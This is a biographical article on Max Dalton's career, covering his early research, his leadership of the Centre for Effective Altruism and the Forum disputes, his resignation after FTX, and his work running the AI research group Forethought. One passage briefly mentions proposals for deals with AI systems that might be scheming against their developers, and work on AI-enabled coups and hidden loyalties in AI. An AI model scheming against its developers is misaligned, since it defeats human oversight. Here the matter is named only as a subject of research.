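# Max Dalton's career, from the Centre for Effective Altruism to AI research at Forethought

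## Who is Max Dalton, and how did he come to lead the Centre for Effective Altruism?

Max Dalton is the director of Forethought, a research nonprofit he co-founded to study how society can get through the arrival of very capable AI. He previously led the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) from early 2019 to February 2023, at first on an interim basis. Before leading CEA, he worked there as a researcher and then as head of the content team.

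Members of the effective altruism (EA) movement use evidence and reasoning to work out how to help others the most, and then try to act on what they find. They give to charities they think are unusually effective and choose careers for their social value. By about 2018, according to *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, over 3,500 people had pledged at least a tenth of their income for life through Giving What We Can, an EA organisation, and more than a thousand people a year were attending the movement's conferences. Members argue a great deal about which problems should come first. The main candidates are global poverty, animal welfare and the long-term future of humanity, which includes the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI. This disagreement led to trouble for Dalton in 2018.

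CEA runs the movement's conferences, supports its local groups and operates the EA Forum, its main online discussion site. Until 2016 it was a minor umbrella body for projects such as Giving What We Can and the careers adviser 80,000 Hours. It then began to build up its own projects. According to *Mistakes we've made*, CEA's public list of its failings, the organisation had 20 staff at the start of 2019 and ten projects that took significant staff time. CEA now thinks that was too many projects.

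### Education and early research

Dalton studied Philosophy, Politics and Economics at Oxford and then took an MSc in Economics at York (Centre for Effective Altruism, *Max Dalton appointed as CEA's Executive Director*, 2019). According to his Forethought staff page, *Max Dalton*, he got a first at Oxford and specialised at York in the economics of technological change.

Dalton then did what he calls, on his EA Forum profile, "some mediocre global priorities research", meaning research into which problems most deserve money and effort. At least one piece is still public. *Estimating the cost-effectiveness of research into neglected diseases* (2014) came out of an internship with the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt at the Global Priorities Project. In it, Dalton asked whether a donor would do more good by paying for research into diseases of poor countries than by paying for existing treatments.

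Nobody knows how hard a malaria vaccine is to make until somebody has made one. Cotton-Barratt had built a model for one-off problems of this kind, and Dalton's study was the first to apply it in detail. In the model, extra money brings forward a discovery that would have happened anyway, and the benefit is the illness that people avoid in the meantime. Dalton measured that benefit in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), a standard unit that combines years of life lost to early death with years lived in ill health. He took the burden of each disease from global health surveys and current research spending from an annual funding survey. Where he had no data, he guessed and said so. For instance, he assumed that 10% more funding produces roughly 3.5% more research (an elasticity of 0.35).

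Dalton estimated that $1,000 of research funding for neglected diseases as a whole would avert a median of 13.9 DALYs, compared with the roughly 20 that Giving What We Can credited to its top charities. The rough 95% interval for the whole field ran from 1.43 to 130. His estimate was 121 DALYs per $1,000 for research into diarrhoeal diseases and 0.058 for leprosy, a gap of about two thousand times that mostly reflects how many people suffer from each. His headline figure left out a side benefit that he thought might be large, which is that once a disease is gone, the money spent studying it can go to something else. He valued this at 46 to 48 cents per dollar invested, with a plausible range of 3 to 80 cents. He concluded that the results justified more detailed research but not yet a change in anyone's priorities.

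Dalton almost certainly wrote the follow-up, Giving What We Can's *Medical Research*, a three-part report from September 2015. It names no author, but the writer mentions having investigated the same issue earlier at the Global Priorities Project, and the contents list includes the 2014 study. The report is more cautious than the study. Its author reviewed the existing literature and found it biased and unreliable, but still thought it likely that some kinds of research funding beat the recommended charities. The report's rough calculations left it unclear whether anyone should spend more time looking for them. The benchmark had also moved, from $50 per DALY (twenty DALYs per $1,000) to the roughly $100 that the 2015 report gave for the top charities. The 2014 average of about $72 would have met the new standard.

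The Org's staff directory entry, *Max Dalton*, lists Giving What We Can and the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre, among the places where he worked as a researcher. The 2015 report supports the first claim. The only evidence for the second is that the institute's website hosts the 2014 study, but Dalton writes in a note there that the internship was at the Global Priorities Project.

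Dalton probably joined CEA's staff in 2016 or 2017. According to the trustees' notice, he joined as a researcher after his two degrees and took over the content team in 2017. When he welcomed a new CEO around the start of 2024, he mentioned seven years at CEA. In his early period there, according to his profile, he helped set up an early version of EA Funds, a service that lets donors give to pooled funds whose managers choose the recipients. During the service's first 21 months, some funds paid out less often than donors expected, partly because each fund had a single manager. CEA's account of those delays does not mention Dalton, and it is unclear how much of the service he built.

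### The Handbook

As head of content, Dalton led redesigns of three things newcomers to effective altruism were likely to see: the website effectivealtruism.org, the EA Forum and the EA Handbook, the last of which got him into trouble.

In *Announcing the Effective Altruism Handbook, 2nd edition*, published on 2 May 2018, Dalton (2018) presented the new edition as an introduction to the movement's core concepts. He and Stefan Schubert chose its essays and adapted conference talks after consulting Ryan Carey, who had edited the first edition three years earlier. Dalton hoped local groups would give the handbook to their members.

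Within two days, readers were objecting on Facebook and then on the Forum. One Forum user had counted pages and found that AI took up 45.7% of the sections on causes. More than half the length of the articles on poverty and animals went to reasons a reader might not choose those causes. The user also pointed out that only 16% of respondents to the movement's own survey named AI as their top cause. The user argued that CEA was entitled to its opinions but was passing them off as the community's, and that it should have called the book something like "CEA's Guide to Effective Altruism".

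Another user defended the balance with a different count, of staff at organisations that posted updates in the EA newsletter. About two thirds worked at organisations focused on the far future, 22% at those focused on poverty and 12% at those focused on animals. By that measure, 45% for AI was not far off. Others replied, fairly, that the count left out several animal groups and people who work on poverty at ordinary development charities or in government. The user who made the count also doubted that a headcount was the right way to divide up a handbook. Both sets of numbers were probably about right, but they described different groups, the people who identify with the movement and the people its organisations employ. The argument was over which group an introductory book should represent.

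Dalton apologised several times over the following days, but denied that CEA wanted to push AI safety as the only thing worth working on. He said AI risk had several articles partly because it is an unusual topic that people easily misread. The poverty and animal articles followed a template with a section on reasons to choose something else, which he had also used for the long-term future, and he was sorry for how they came across. The selection was also limited because the book grew out of a series for effectivealtruism.org, so it contained only material that CEA had produced or that came from its events. He had failed to reconsider this when the format changed. He called not consulting more widely "clearly a mistake", but doubted that democracy suits editorial decisions. He told one reader that CEA's best guess favoured work on the long-term future and that this explained the choices in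 the book.

He promised to label the book as CEA's own, to consult other organisations and to add articles. Minor changes were in place by 23 May. According to a later update beneath CEA's announcement, the change of leadership and the new Forum had made a third edition a lower priority, and it had no release date. A newer version eventually followed, and CEA writes in its list of mistakes that it took criticism of the second edition into account when developing the new one.

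CEA's leadership publicly discussed the same question later that year. Writing for CEA, Vaughan and Larissa Hesketh-Rowe, then its CEO, distinguished work that describes what the community thinks from work that recommends what it should think, and admitted that they were unsure whom CEA ought to represent. In May 2019 Aaron Gertler, who had taken over Dalton's content role, acknowledged in a comment under *EA Still Needs an Updated and Representative Introductory Guidebook* that the Handbook "isn't an ideal resource". In its list of mistakes, CEA agrees with the critics that the book claimed to represent EA thinking as a whole but in fact represented some of CEA's staff. The list also includes a similar problem with effectivealtruism.org, whose homepage reading list from late 2017 to early 2021 covered several long-term causes but left out global poverty, then the most popular cause in the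 survey. Dalton ran the content team when this omission began and led CEA for most of the time it lasted.

### The new Forum

The EA Forum had been running since 2014, and CEA took it over from Carey in 2017. By mid-2018, the company that hosted it was about to stop doing so. On 19 July, in a Forum post that Dalton and four colleagues signed, CEA proposed rebuilding the site on the code of LessWrong, a related discussion site about rationality and AI. Off-the-shelf software was less suitable, the old code was brittle, and building a new system from scratch would have repeated work that the LessWrong team had just done.

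The Centre for Effective Altruism planned to rank posts on the new site by votes and engagement, rather than by date as on the old one, so that a good post would not sink just because newer ones followed it. Votes from users with more karma, the points a user earns from other people's votes, would also count for more. The staff admitted that this was more "elitist" but defended it as a way to keep standards of discussion high. One commenter worried that the karma system might be subtly harming LessWrong, and that copying it could spread the harm to a second community.

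Dalton was to become the fourth moderator. Under the plan, moderators would give writers detailed feedback as well as remove spam. According to its *Additional plans for the new EA Forum* (2018), CEA would also fund monthly prizes of $1,000, $500 and $200 for the best posts, judged by the moderators and the three users with the most karma.

The new Effective Altruism Forum was live by the start of November, when the Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA update, October/November 2018* (2018) reported the launch and credited Dalton with a post on the Forum's purpose. Dalton argued that it usually takes many people to develop an idea fully, so a community that wants to make intellectual progress needs somewhere to share drafts and get feedback, a way to search earlier work, common norms, a body of shared knowledge, and a list of open questions. Habryka (2018), in *The new Effective Altruism forum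 just launched*, quoted much of this approvingly when he announced the site to LessWrong's readers on 8 November.

In a comment under that announcement, Dalton thanked the LessWrong team, writing that the Forum would not exist in its present form without them, and explained how CEA had departed from their design. The Forum had no curated section, and it replaced LessWrong's "meta" category, for talk about the site itself, with a broader "community" category that also included organisational news and arguments about the movement. Dalton hoped that new users would "hit the intellectual side of the Forum" before they saw community posts. A week later, in *The Frontpage/Community distinction*, Dalton (2018) explained more fully that community discussion can seem insular or confusing to outsiders, and that some readers want only one kind of post.

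The idea was sensible, but the barrier was too weak. In April 2022, posts about the community began to grow faster than other posts, and after the scandals of the following winter, CEA removed them from the front page's main list.

### The change of leadership in 2019

Five people led CEA between 2016 and 2019, and CEA now thinks its board gave too little guidance to them and to the handovers. Hesketh-Rowe moved from the Giving What We Can team to head of community and then chief operating officer, before becoming CEO in early 2018. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Announcing a change of leadership at CEA* (2019), dated 8 February, says that she had agreed to step down and that Dalton would serve as interim Executive Director while CEA looked for a successor. It praises her work, especially as chief operating officer. The only reason it gives for her departure is that she, the British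 trustees, the American board and the managers all thought it best for CEA. Later CEA pages date Dalton's interim appointment to January, so he had probably started before the announcement.

The search lasted until October. CEA describes it as the organization's first in-depth executive search with the board involved throughout. Cotton-Barratt, whom Dalton had worked with as an intern, led the committee. Its other members were Julia Wise, who moderated the Forum alongside Dalton; Nick Beckstead, who had managed two of the EA Funds; Will MacAskill, the philosopher who co-founded CEA; and Jenna Peters, the project manager. Holden Karnofsky, then head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, advised the committee extensively, and Claire Zabel, a CEA trustee, joined some of the discussions. Karnofsky and Zabel both contributed to the final recommendation to the board.

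The committee asked more than 70 stakeholders to suggest candidates and looked closely at about a dozen people, including Dalton. He had the advantage of nine months in the job, and some of the people judging him knew him well. The trustees announced his appointment on 18 October 2019. The Centre for Effective Altruism's announcement credits him with meeting outside commitments more consistently, keeping donors and the board informed, and good staff morale. This is an employer's praise for someone it has just hired, but the first item at least addresses a known weakness, since CEA had repeatedly missed its announced dates for grant rounds in 2018.

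The notice also said that CEA had often fallen short in the past and that Dalton planned to write about its mistakes. Some readers took this as a hint of worse problems. On 14 November CEA added a note saying that it had not meant to imply this and had softened the wording.

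## What did Dalton do as Executive Director, and why did he leave?

When Dalton took over, CEA was losing staff and missing deadlines. It had kept only 53% of its staff in 2018, and it admitted to "significant challenges" when it made his appointment permanent in October 2019. The change of leadership also delayed the review of 2018 and the plans for 2019 that CEA had promised, and in April 2019 CEA said it might not publish either that year.

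While Dalton was interim head, CEA mostly tried to run its existing projects better. According to CEA, it avoided irreversible changes so that the next Executive Director could choose its direction. Staff began logging the promises they made to outsiders, asked community members what they wanted, and got more usable feedback on their work. At the end of 2019 CEA had 18 full-time staff and two full-time contractors. It spent about $6.24 million that year, some $700,000 under budget, partly because it made fewer grants. About two thirds of its funding came from Open Philanthropy. Joan Gass, who had co-founded a non-profit, joined as Managing Director shortly after Dalton's appointment and shared management of the teams with him.

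### What CEA kept and what it gave up

Dalton (2020), in *CEA's plans for 2020*, set out a narrower role for CEA. It would look after the conferences, local groups and Forum where people learn about effective altruism and decide how to act on it. It would promote the movement's principles rather than any one cause, using global health or existential risk as illustrations. Putting this in writing was significant after the trouble over the Handbook. Dalton thought other organisations were better placed to build communities around single causes, promote particular careers, encourage giving and do research.

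Giving What We Can and EA Funds did not fit this plan. Dalton considered both important, but he thought they would achieve more with their own leaders and more staff time. During 2020, CEA made Giving What We Can a separate operation under Luke Freeman, who reported to the board instead of to Dalton. New pledges in Freeman's first three months were triple those in the same months of 2019, which gives some support to Dalton's view, though the period is short. CEA also hired Jonas Vollmer to lead EA Funds, which later split off too. It closed EA Grants, which had funded individuals' projects.

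For 2021, CEA organised its work around recruiting new members, retaining existing ones and reducing risks to the movement. It would recruit mainly through student groups, especially at highly ranked universities, where it expected to find many people who would later be influential. Students also have free time, flexible plans and an openness to new ideas. CEA acknowledged that they take years to achieve anything and may lose interest in the meantime. It decided not to try to reach mid-career professionals or wealthy donors. CEA called the strategy a medium-sized change from 2019 and a larger one from 2018 and before. It also published a list of things it was not doing and invited people who wanted to start community-building projects to get in touch.

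By November 2021, CEA was calling the people it wanted more of "highly-engaged EAs" (CEA, 2021). The term meant people who care impartially about others, think very carefully about how to help and take significant action, most likely through their careers. CEA applied it only after an interview or on other strong evidence, such as a job at a demanding organisation with close ties to the movement.

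The student strategy had mixed results. In late 2021 and early 2022, CEA tried to give extra support to groups at top universities, but this did not work as it had hoped, and it passed the work to Open Philanthropy within months. Open Philanthropy supplied only money. CEA had hoped others would provide advice and retreats, but nobody did, so by the end of 2022 it was looking into providing them itself again. Its eight-week mentoring scheme for newer university groups went much better, with 208 organisers taking part in 2022, about ten times as many as in 2021.

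### Five times the connections, ten times the reading

Dalton had warned in the 2020 plan that it would be harmful to judge CEA by any simple metric, but its main programmes each came to have a headline number. Conferences were measured by the number of new connections between attendees, and the Forum by the time people spent on the site. Dalton used both numbers to sum up his four years in the role in CEA's *Max Dalton transitioning to an advisory role* (2023). He wrote that, compared with 2019, CEA's events were producing five times as many new connections and people were spending ten times as long on the Forum.

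The Forum figure is consistent with what CEA reported at the time. Page views grew by 90% in 2020, logged-in hours doubled in the year to November 2021, and engagement grew 2.9 times in 2022. Multiplying these gives about an elevenfold increase, although page views are not quite the same as time spent.

The figures for events are harder to reconcile. In late 2021, CEA expected to make twice as many connections that year as in 2019. Its executive office then reported, in *2022 was a year of continued growth for CEA and our programs*, that connections had grown fivefold since 2021, to around 80,000. That would put 2022 at about ten times the 2019 level, double what Dalton claimed. Ben West, who ran CEA after him, put the growth from 2021 to 2022 at only about twofold, which implies roughly four times the 2019 level and is close to Dalton's figure. The reported fivefold rise seems to be the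 outlier, unless 2021 ended far below the forecast.

CEA grew between 2019 and 2022. In 2019 it ran two EA Global conferences for a little over a thousand people in total and supported three community-run ones. In 2022 it held three EA Globals and nine community-run conferences, and funded or ran 24 smaller events. Attendees' average satisfaction reached 8.9 out of 10, its highest ever. CEA's headcount nearly doubled in 2021 and roughly doubled again in 2022. CEA admitted that it had controlled conference costs badly, and the events programme finished somewhat over the top of its budget range.

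None of this shows how much good the growth did, since a connection can lead to a job or to nothing. Time spent on the Forum also rose when the news was bad, and part of the 2022 increase came from people reading about the collapse of FTX.

CEA came closer to measuring impact with a set of case studies in 2020, when it surveyed 145 members of groups whose organisers it had funded through ten large grants the year before. Staff judged that 86 of them had taken significant action based on a good understanding of EA ideas. They then estimated how much difference the group had made to each of the 86, and rated 64 cases weak, 19 moderate and three strong. One of the strong cases was a technical researcher who had gone to more than twenty of the group's events, and for whom one of its retreats was a step towards the job. In a typical weak case, the person had chosen a job based on EA principles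 and pledged a tenth of their income, but staff gave the group less of the credit.

In this exercise, CEA rightly considered what people would have done otherwise. But it was grading its own grants, and it relied heavily on what members said about themselves. If the grades are about right, a good deal of the value came from very few people, and the total number of connections is a poor measure of whether CEA was finding more such people.

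Other evidence has similar problems. Charity Entrepreneurship, which trains people to found charities, found 13 of its 64 top-scoring candidates through CEA's conferences. It valued the five co-founders who came that way at $1.25 million or more, without subtracting those who would have found the programme anyway. In a Forum survey, 40% of respondents said they had applied for a job because of the Forum, but CEA thought the true figure was about half that, because keen users are more likely to answer surveys.

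### The red-teaming critique

"Red teaming" means deliberately attacking a plan to find its weak points. CEA ran the EA Forum's *Criticism and Red Teaming Contest*, opening it in June 2022 and announcing the winners in October. One anonymous entry, *Red teaming CEA's community building work*, examined CEA's own projects one by one, using almost entirely public information.

Many of the worst problems came before Dalton. Three successive funding schemes, EA Ventures, EA Grants and Community Building Grants, had too few staff, gave out less money than planned and never got a proper public evaluation. EA Grants and Community Building Grants paid out about $2 million in 2018 and 2019, when CEA had planned about $6 million. The critic thought CEA had not learned from the failure of EA Ventures because it never wrote a post-mortem. The critic also credited Dalton's team with significant progress,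 which they attributed to stable leadership and a larger, more experienced staff.

Some complaints did apply to Dalton's own years. CEA still published few evaluations of its work, and it still favoured long-term causes in resources it ran for the whole movement. The critic called CEA's public list of mistakes "worse than nothing" because it left out or played down many mistakes and made CEA look more open than it was.

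Dalton had checked a draft of the review for errors, and he replied at length after publication. He called it a public service but rejected much of its advice. He had considered hiring an evaluation specialist, but thought that events staff and others who ran programmes were worth more, since they had helped CEA roughly quadruple its events capacity that year. He was unsure that public reports were worth producing, partly because they would draw on data that CEA could not easily share. He also doubted that experiments would help much, because CEA, unlike a malaria charity, had no clean outcome to measure. He preferred interviews, case studies and repeated small changes, much as a young company does before it knows what its customers want. As evidence that CEA's work was worthwhile, he pointed to a survey by Open Philanthropy, an outside organisation but also CEA's largest funder.

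The critic also wanted a public list of CEA's commitments, so that others could see whether it was meeting them. Dalton said that CEA now generally avoided making public commitments about its plans. The critic replied that this did not help people who needed to plan around CEA, and that a cautious date with an honest margin of error would serve them better. Dalton then qualified his answer, saying that CEA did announce events and application rounds in advance and had mainly stopped giving dates for improvements to its programmes.

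Dalton and the critic disagreed most deeply about whom CEA answers to. Dalton thought oversight was the board's job, and that a few well-informed people would do it better than a public debate. The board and the funders together sent him critical feedback about once a week. The critic replied that the board favoured long-term causes more than the movement did, so it was unlikely to stop CEA from doing the same. Dalton said he and the board had considered appointing an ombudsman and had not ruled it out, though he doubted it would change much.

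Dalton conceded several smaller points. CEA rewrote its list of mistakes to include many that the critic had found, and published a page on how it chooses and moderates content. He agreed that CEA had wrongly used a Twitter account in the movement's name to advertise its own jobs. He also admitted that since 2019 CEA had sometimes discouraged others from working in an area, mostly by accident, and called this a significant mistake.

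The critic commented again in February 2023, on Dalton's resignation post on the Forum, *Transitioning to an advisory role*. They thanked him for engaging so constructively and wrote that CEA had become "dramatically stronger" under him. They also said they had often disagreed with him about strategy.

### FTX and the resignation

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the best-known members of the movement and one of its largest donors. It collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. The movement lost a major source of money and came under heavy press scrutiny. CEA was legally a project of Effective Ventures (EV), a pair of charities, one British and one American, and EV's board members and some of its staff spent much of their time on the crisis.

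CEA published its annual review a few weeks later. Its summary line, "2022 was a year of continued growth for CEA and our programs", annoyed some readers, who found it strange to lead with growth after such a disaster. One accepted that the programmes had done fine but thought it had been a terrible year for CEA's larger goals, and that after an event of this size the usual metrics mattered less than strategy. Another noted that the risk from FTX had not come up in a criticism contest with more than 200 entries.

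The person who answered for CEA, almost certainly Dalton, argued that a review of CEA is different from a review of effective altruism. He said CEA was responsible for its conferences, groups and websites, most of which had a good year. He admitted that the post should have warned readers at the top that it was not mainly about FTX, and that it should have mentioned a dip in staff morale. He also acknowledged that his defence was weaker for CEA's community health team, which was supposed to look out for risks to the whole movement but had neither prioritised nor removed the risk from FTX. He did not yet know whether that was a mistake or a reasonable choice to work on other risks.

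The crisis also changed Dalton's job. Until November he had mainly built a team and its products, work he loved. Afterwards he worked long, unpredictable hours dealing with journalists, lawyers and stakeholders, which he thought he was less good at. In a statement that CEA published on 16 February 2023, he announced his resignation and gave the strain on his mental health as the reason. He planned to stay on as an adviser.

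### The search for a successor

Dalton wanted to step down at once, but EV's boards needed time to choose even a temporary replacement. Ben West, a colleague at CEA, therefore became "Transition Coordinator". In a comment under *Transitioning to an advisory role*, he described this as doing the minimum needed to keep CEA running and start a search. Dalton had been trying for some time to have CEA run by its leadership team rather than its director, which probably made the gap easier to manage. In April the boards made West Interim Managing Director. West thought CEA needed someone who could commit to at least four years, and he did not feel able to promise that.

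The boards asked a committee of Claire Zabel, Dalton and Michelle Hutchinson to find a permanent head. The committee told Forum readers that it would welcome candidates who wanted to change CEA a great deal, as well as ones who would build on its existing work. One reader worried that this combined two hard decisions, choosing a person and choosing a strategy, and asked for a chance to comment before CEA committed to a new direction. Dalton said that the committee had discussed posting candidates' plans anonymously on the Forum but did not agree on whether this made sense.

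The committee had expected to approach between ten and thirty people. By the time Zabel, Dalton and Hutchinson wrote *Progress report on CEA's search for a new CEO*, it had received over 400 nominations and approached more than 150 people. It had spoken to about 60, with Dalton holding most of the conversations, and over 25 had applied. Around 20 applicants drafted a strategy for CEA, which the committee judged more on the reasoning than on whether it agreed with the plan. It was then looking closely at fewer than five people and had about ten more on hold.

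Dalton wrote that he had felt confused more often in this work than in most of his earlier work. He thought outreach had started about two weeks late because he had been slow to ask for advice. The committee learned less from one early test than he had hoped, because he had tried it out on people with much less experience than the real candidates. He got unstuck when he stopped looking for reasons to reject people and looked for the few who excited him most.

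A reader asked why nobody had hired professional recruiters. One of the committee's advisers answered that outside firms had often been unhelpful or even harmful because they misunderstood what EA organisations wanted. The adviser also conceded that the committee could have looked harder at what such firms offer. The reader was not convinced, and thought a good consultant should be able to learn a client's values.

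On 28 December 2023, CEA (2023) announced that Zachary Robinson would be its next CEO, the new title for Dalton's old post. The committee had considered hundreds of possible candidates and used dozens of blinded work tests, in which markers do not know whose work they are reading. Robinson was already the chief executive of EV's American charity, and the board members who announced the choice had worked with him there.

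Another Forum user asked whether the result had been obvious from the start. Dalton replied that Robinson had been among the committee's five to ten most promising people at the start, and that the committee had therefore spent too much time on the search. He was less sure how much shorter the search should have been. Some of the other leading candidates were unknown to the committee when it began, so a wider search could easily have ended differently. He thought a thorough process would also strengthen Robinson's position with the staff and the community. Robinson's commitments to EV might have kept him from starting before mid-February anyway.

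Dalton offered to keep advising Robinson and CEA's leadership team when they needed him. After seven years at the organisation, he took a break before looking for the work that became Forethought.

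## What does Dalton do at Forethought, and what has he said about AI?

Forethought started as a collection of shared documents. Dalton and his future colleagues ran seminars to explore the ideas in them, began work as a team in mid-2024, and announced the organisation on 11 March 2025. Forethought called itself an "AI macrostrategy research group". Macrostrategy is research on which large-scale questions and actions matter most for how the future goes. Dalton's co-founders were Will MacAskill, who had sat on the committee that chose Dalton to run CEA; Tom Davidson, who had written reports on AI timelines at Open Philanthropy; and Amrit Sidhu-Brar, now the director of operations.

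The name is confusing because MacAskill had also been involved in an older body, the Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research. The founders started the research group using the foundation's legal and administrative set-up, but they wound down the foundation's fellowships and public activities and consider the group a new project. They apologised for the confusion and said they had considered about 500 names and liked none better.

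### What the group set out to study

Much of the work on the dangers of advanced AI is about alignment, or getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Forethought's founders thought many other problems were more neglected, and they launched with two research agendas.

One was preparing for an intelligence explosion, a period of very fast AI progress driven by AI systems doing AI research. If that progress spread to the rest of science and industry, governments might have to deal with new weapons of mass destruction, automated armies and claims that digital minds deserve rights, all within a few years. The group has since done a lot of work on "AI-enabled coups", in which a few people use AI to seize power.

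The other agenda was about how to reach a very good future. People who care about the long term have mostly tried to prevent extinction and similar catastrophes, but a civilisation could survive and still fall far short of its potential. The founders wanted to describe a "viatopia", a state of the world that is very likely to lead to a very good future. They also planned to study who should get the resources of space, and how AI might affect what people believe. They were not confident that either agenda was the best way to frame the work.

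The founders planned to keep Forethought small and to hire from the handful of people with the best records on hard questions about AI. They would write for specialists in think tanks, companies and government instead of working directly with policymakers. They would take strange ideas seriously, and senior researchers could choose their own topics and publish freely. They modelled Forethought on the Future of Humanity Institute and Open Philanthropy's Worldview Investigations team, neither of which still exists.

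The group has since relaxed some of this. It had nine people in October 2025 and was still small by November 2026, when Forethought's *About us* listed 14 staff. The page also names policymakers and the general public among the group's audiences.

At the launch, the founders wrote that AI systems might be doing most AI research within two to eight years, or between 2027 and 2033. Dalton does not seem to have published a forecast of his own. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, by September 2026 OpenAI had a system that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days, and was working toward an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

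### Running the group

Dalton was still listed as director in November 2026. He also manages most of the staff, according to a research fellow who had been at Forethought about six weeks when it was recruiting in October 2025. The fellow wrote on the EA Forum that Dalton gave detailed weekly feedback on what had gone well and what could improve, asked for feedback on himself, and seemed to take it seriously.

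Lizka Vaintrob, a researcher who had joined about a year earlier, described his management in more detail. He helped her focus on work she believed in, sorted out whatever was holding her up, and pushed her to turn messy diagrams into documents other people could read. She had worried about which topics were in scope, so they agreed that she would work on whatever seemed important and he would tell her if she strayed too far, which he had not yet needed to do. These employees were writing publicly about their manager while the organisation was hiring, so their accounts were likely to be positive.

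Vaintrob also had criticisms of Forethought. When Dalton asked her to help draft a note about the open roles, she warned him that anything she wrote would be idiosyncratic and include criticism, and he told her to go ahead. In the resulting post, she wrote that the team's range of worldviews was too narrow, and that colleagues could be better at working on joint projects and at giving each other the right feedback at the right time. She also thought the group was too quick to look for solvable problems, and should more often admit to being confused and try to understand what was happening.

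In the comments she went further, saying she thought most of Forethought's work built on ideas from a small cluster of people, including Joe Carlsmith, formerly of Open Philanthropy, and Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research. She suspected that her colleagues were partly deferring to these people, and that this made it easy to miss background assumptions her colleagues did not share. For example, proposals to make deals with AI systems that might be scheming against their developers seemed to her to assume a lot about what kind of entity such a system would be.

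Dalton agreed with most of Vaintrob's criticisms, including that most of the team held views like those of Carlsmith, Shlegeris and Greenblatt, though he doubted deference was the main reason. He also agreed that the group tended to think in terms of welfare and consequences, but said its members often did not endorse this on reflection. He wanted to hire people who would explore other perspectives, such as "gradual disempowerment", the idea that humans could gradually lose control of society without any AI seizing power. He also pointed out that Vaintrob herself supplied some of the variety she was asking for.

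Dalton defended the group's record on collaboration and feedback, saying that most of its papers had several authors and that most of those partnerships had gone well. Even the failed project Vaintrob cited, an attempt to compare the value of Forethought's kind of work with that of technical AI safety, had led to a published post. Staff commented on each other's drafts every week and reviewed all their colleagues at each retreat. He wanted to add monthly reviews, and warned that people who did not want a fair amount of feedback might not enjoy working there.

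It is hard to tell from outside whether people agree because they defer or because they reached the same view independently. The difference may not matter much for Vaintrob's main worry, since a team with similar views is likely to miss similar things either way. The new research fellow also feared that Forethought was "a bit of an echo chamber", and another colleague who shared the worry described the six researchers' views as fairly correlated. MacAskill, who did not want outsiders to see Forethought as his personal organisation, replied that the team disagreed about many things, including the risk of an AI takeover, whether to pause AI development, and whether deals with AI systems make sense. By November 2026 Vaintrob was no longer on the staff list.

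Dalton also told applicants that Stefan Torges had recently joined to help turn papers into action, such as by urging AI companies to adopt safeguards and developing policy ideas. He hoped this would let researchers focus on research, but admitted that the group was still working out how to do it and might fail. Torges, Forethought's Head of Strategic Initiatives, has focused on AI-enabled coups. According to Forethought's *Careers*, this kind of work includes developing ways to audit AI systems for "secret loyalties" (hidden dispositions to serve one person or group), commenting on companies' policies, and helping think tanks draft legislation. This work is closer to government than the founders had planned in March 2025.

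### Who pays for it

At its launch, Forethought had enough money to last until about March 2026, all from two wealthy donors. The founders wanted another $1–2 million, partly so that they would not depend on just two donors. They did not name the donors. A Forum commenter asked why, since the group supposedly valued transparency and AI was full of conflicts of interest, but nobody seems to have answered.

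The commenter had a point, because Forethought advises staff at AI companies and readers cannot check whether either donor has a stake in one. When somebody later asked whether Forethought took money from employees of such companies, its director of operations said that it was very happy to, and that it monitored how much of its funding came from them.

Forethought raised $5.2 million over roughly the following year, according to its page on Manifund, a site for funding charitable projects. In late 2025 it asked for another $3.9 million to expand and operate until June 2027, or $2.4 million to operate until then without expanding. Its *2025 Fundraiser* put the 2026 budget at $4.1 million for about 13 full-time staff without the expansion, or $5.1 million for about 16 with it.

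Forethought posted a shorter appeal on the Forum on 21 November 2025. Dalton almost certainly wrote it, since it begins "I lead Forethought". He explained that because the work was unusual, it depended on private donors who shared the group's outlook, and few of them could easily fill the funding gap. He thought this style of research had a strong track record but called Forethought "a high variance bet" because the organisation was young, its research aimed for a few big successes, and its priorities might change after people had given. He also thought it unclear how anyone could make even a rough calculation of the work's value, the kind of calculation he had made for neglected diseases in his first research job.

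Dalton mentioned that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, had evaluated Forethought and was recommending it to donors. A reader asked why Coefficient had not filled the funding gap with money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna that has long supplied most of Coefficient's funds. Dalton replied that Coefficient was still excited about recommending Forethought, but had recently confirmed with Good Ventures that Forethought did not fit the foundation's "specific preferences at the moment". He could not speak to Good Ventures' reasons. MacAskill has linked the lack of funding to the foundation's decision to support a narrower set of causes. This was a big change for Dalton from CEA, which had relied mainly on Open Philanthropy.

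Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind who gives out grants through Manifund, invited Forethought to apply and supported it. He said he had not engaged much with its research and was relying partly on the views of people he respected.

A critic who had read several of the papers was less impressed in a 2026 comment on Manifund, which discussed the group's paper on whether automating AI research would set off an intelligence explosion. The answer depends on how much extra progress each increase in research effort brings. Above a certain threshold, progress feeds on itself and accelerates. The paper's estimates for computer vision ran from 0.8 to 2.4, on both sides of the threshold, so the data could support either answer. The critic also saw no evidence of how likely AI-enabled coups were compared with other threats, and asked what findings would convince Forethought that a major part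 of its agenda was wrong.

No one from the group appears to have replied to that either. The achievements listed on Forethought's *Donate* page are mostly cases of influence. For example, the careers adviser 80,000 Hours told the group that its research was one of the main influences on a new ranking of the world's problems. The research also led the investor Geoff Ralston to found a venture fund for AI safety. This is decent evidence that people listen to Forethought, but it does not answer the critic, who had asked for signs that the risks had fallen.

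### Dalton's own views on AI

Dalton has said little about AI in public under his own name. None of the 12 items in Forethought's newsletters between 17 October and 18 November 2026 lists him as an author or guest. He does not appear in the five interviews released between January and April 2026 on Forethought's podcast, *ForeCast*. The guests were colleagues such as Davidson, MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, and outside experts. He may have contributed to pieces published under the organisation's name, but there is no way to tell which parts are his. In one Forum comment, he wondered whether somebody should print out a lot of AI safety papers and store them somewhere safe, adding that this was "probably a dumb idea".

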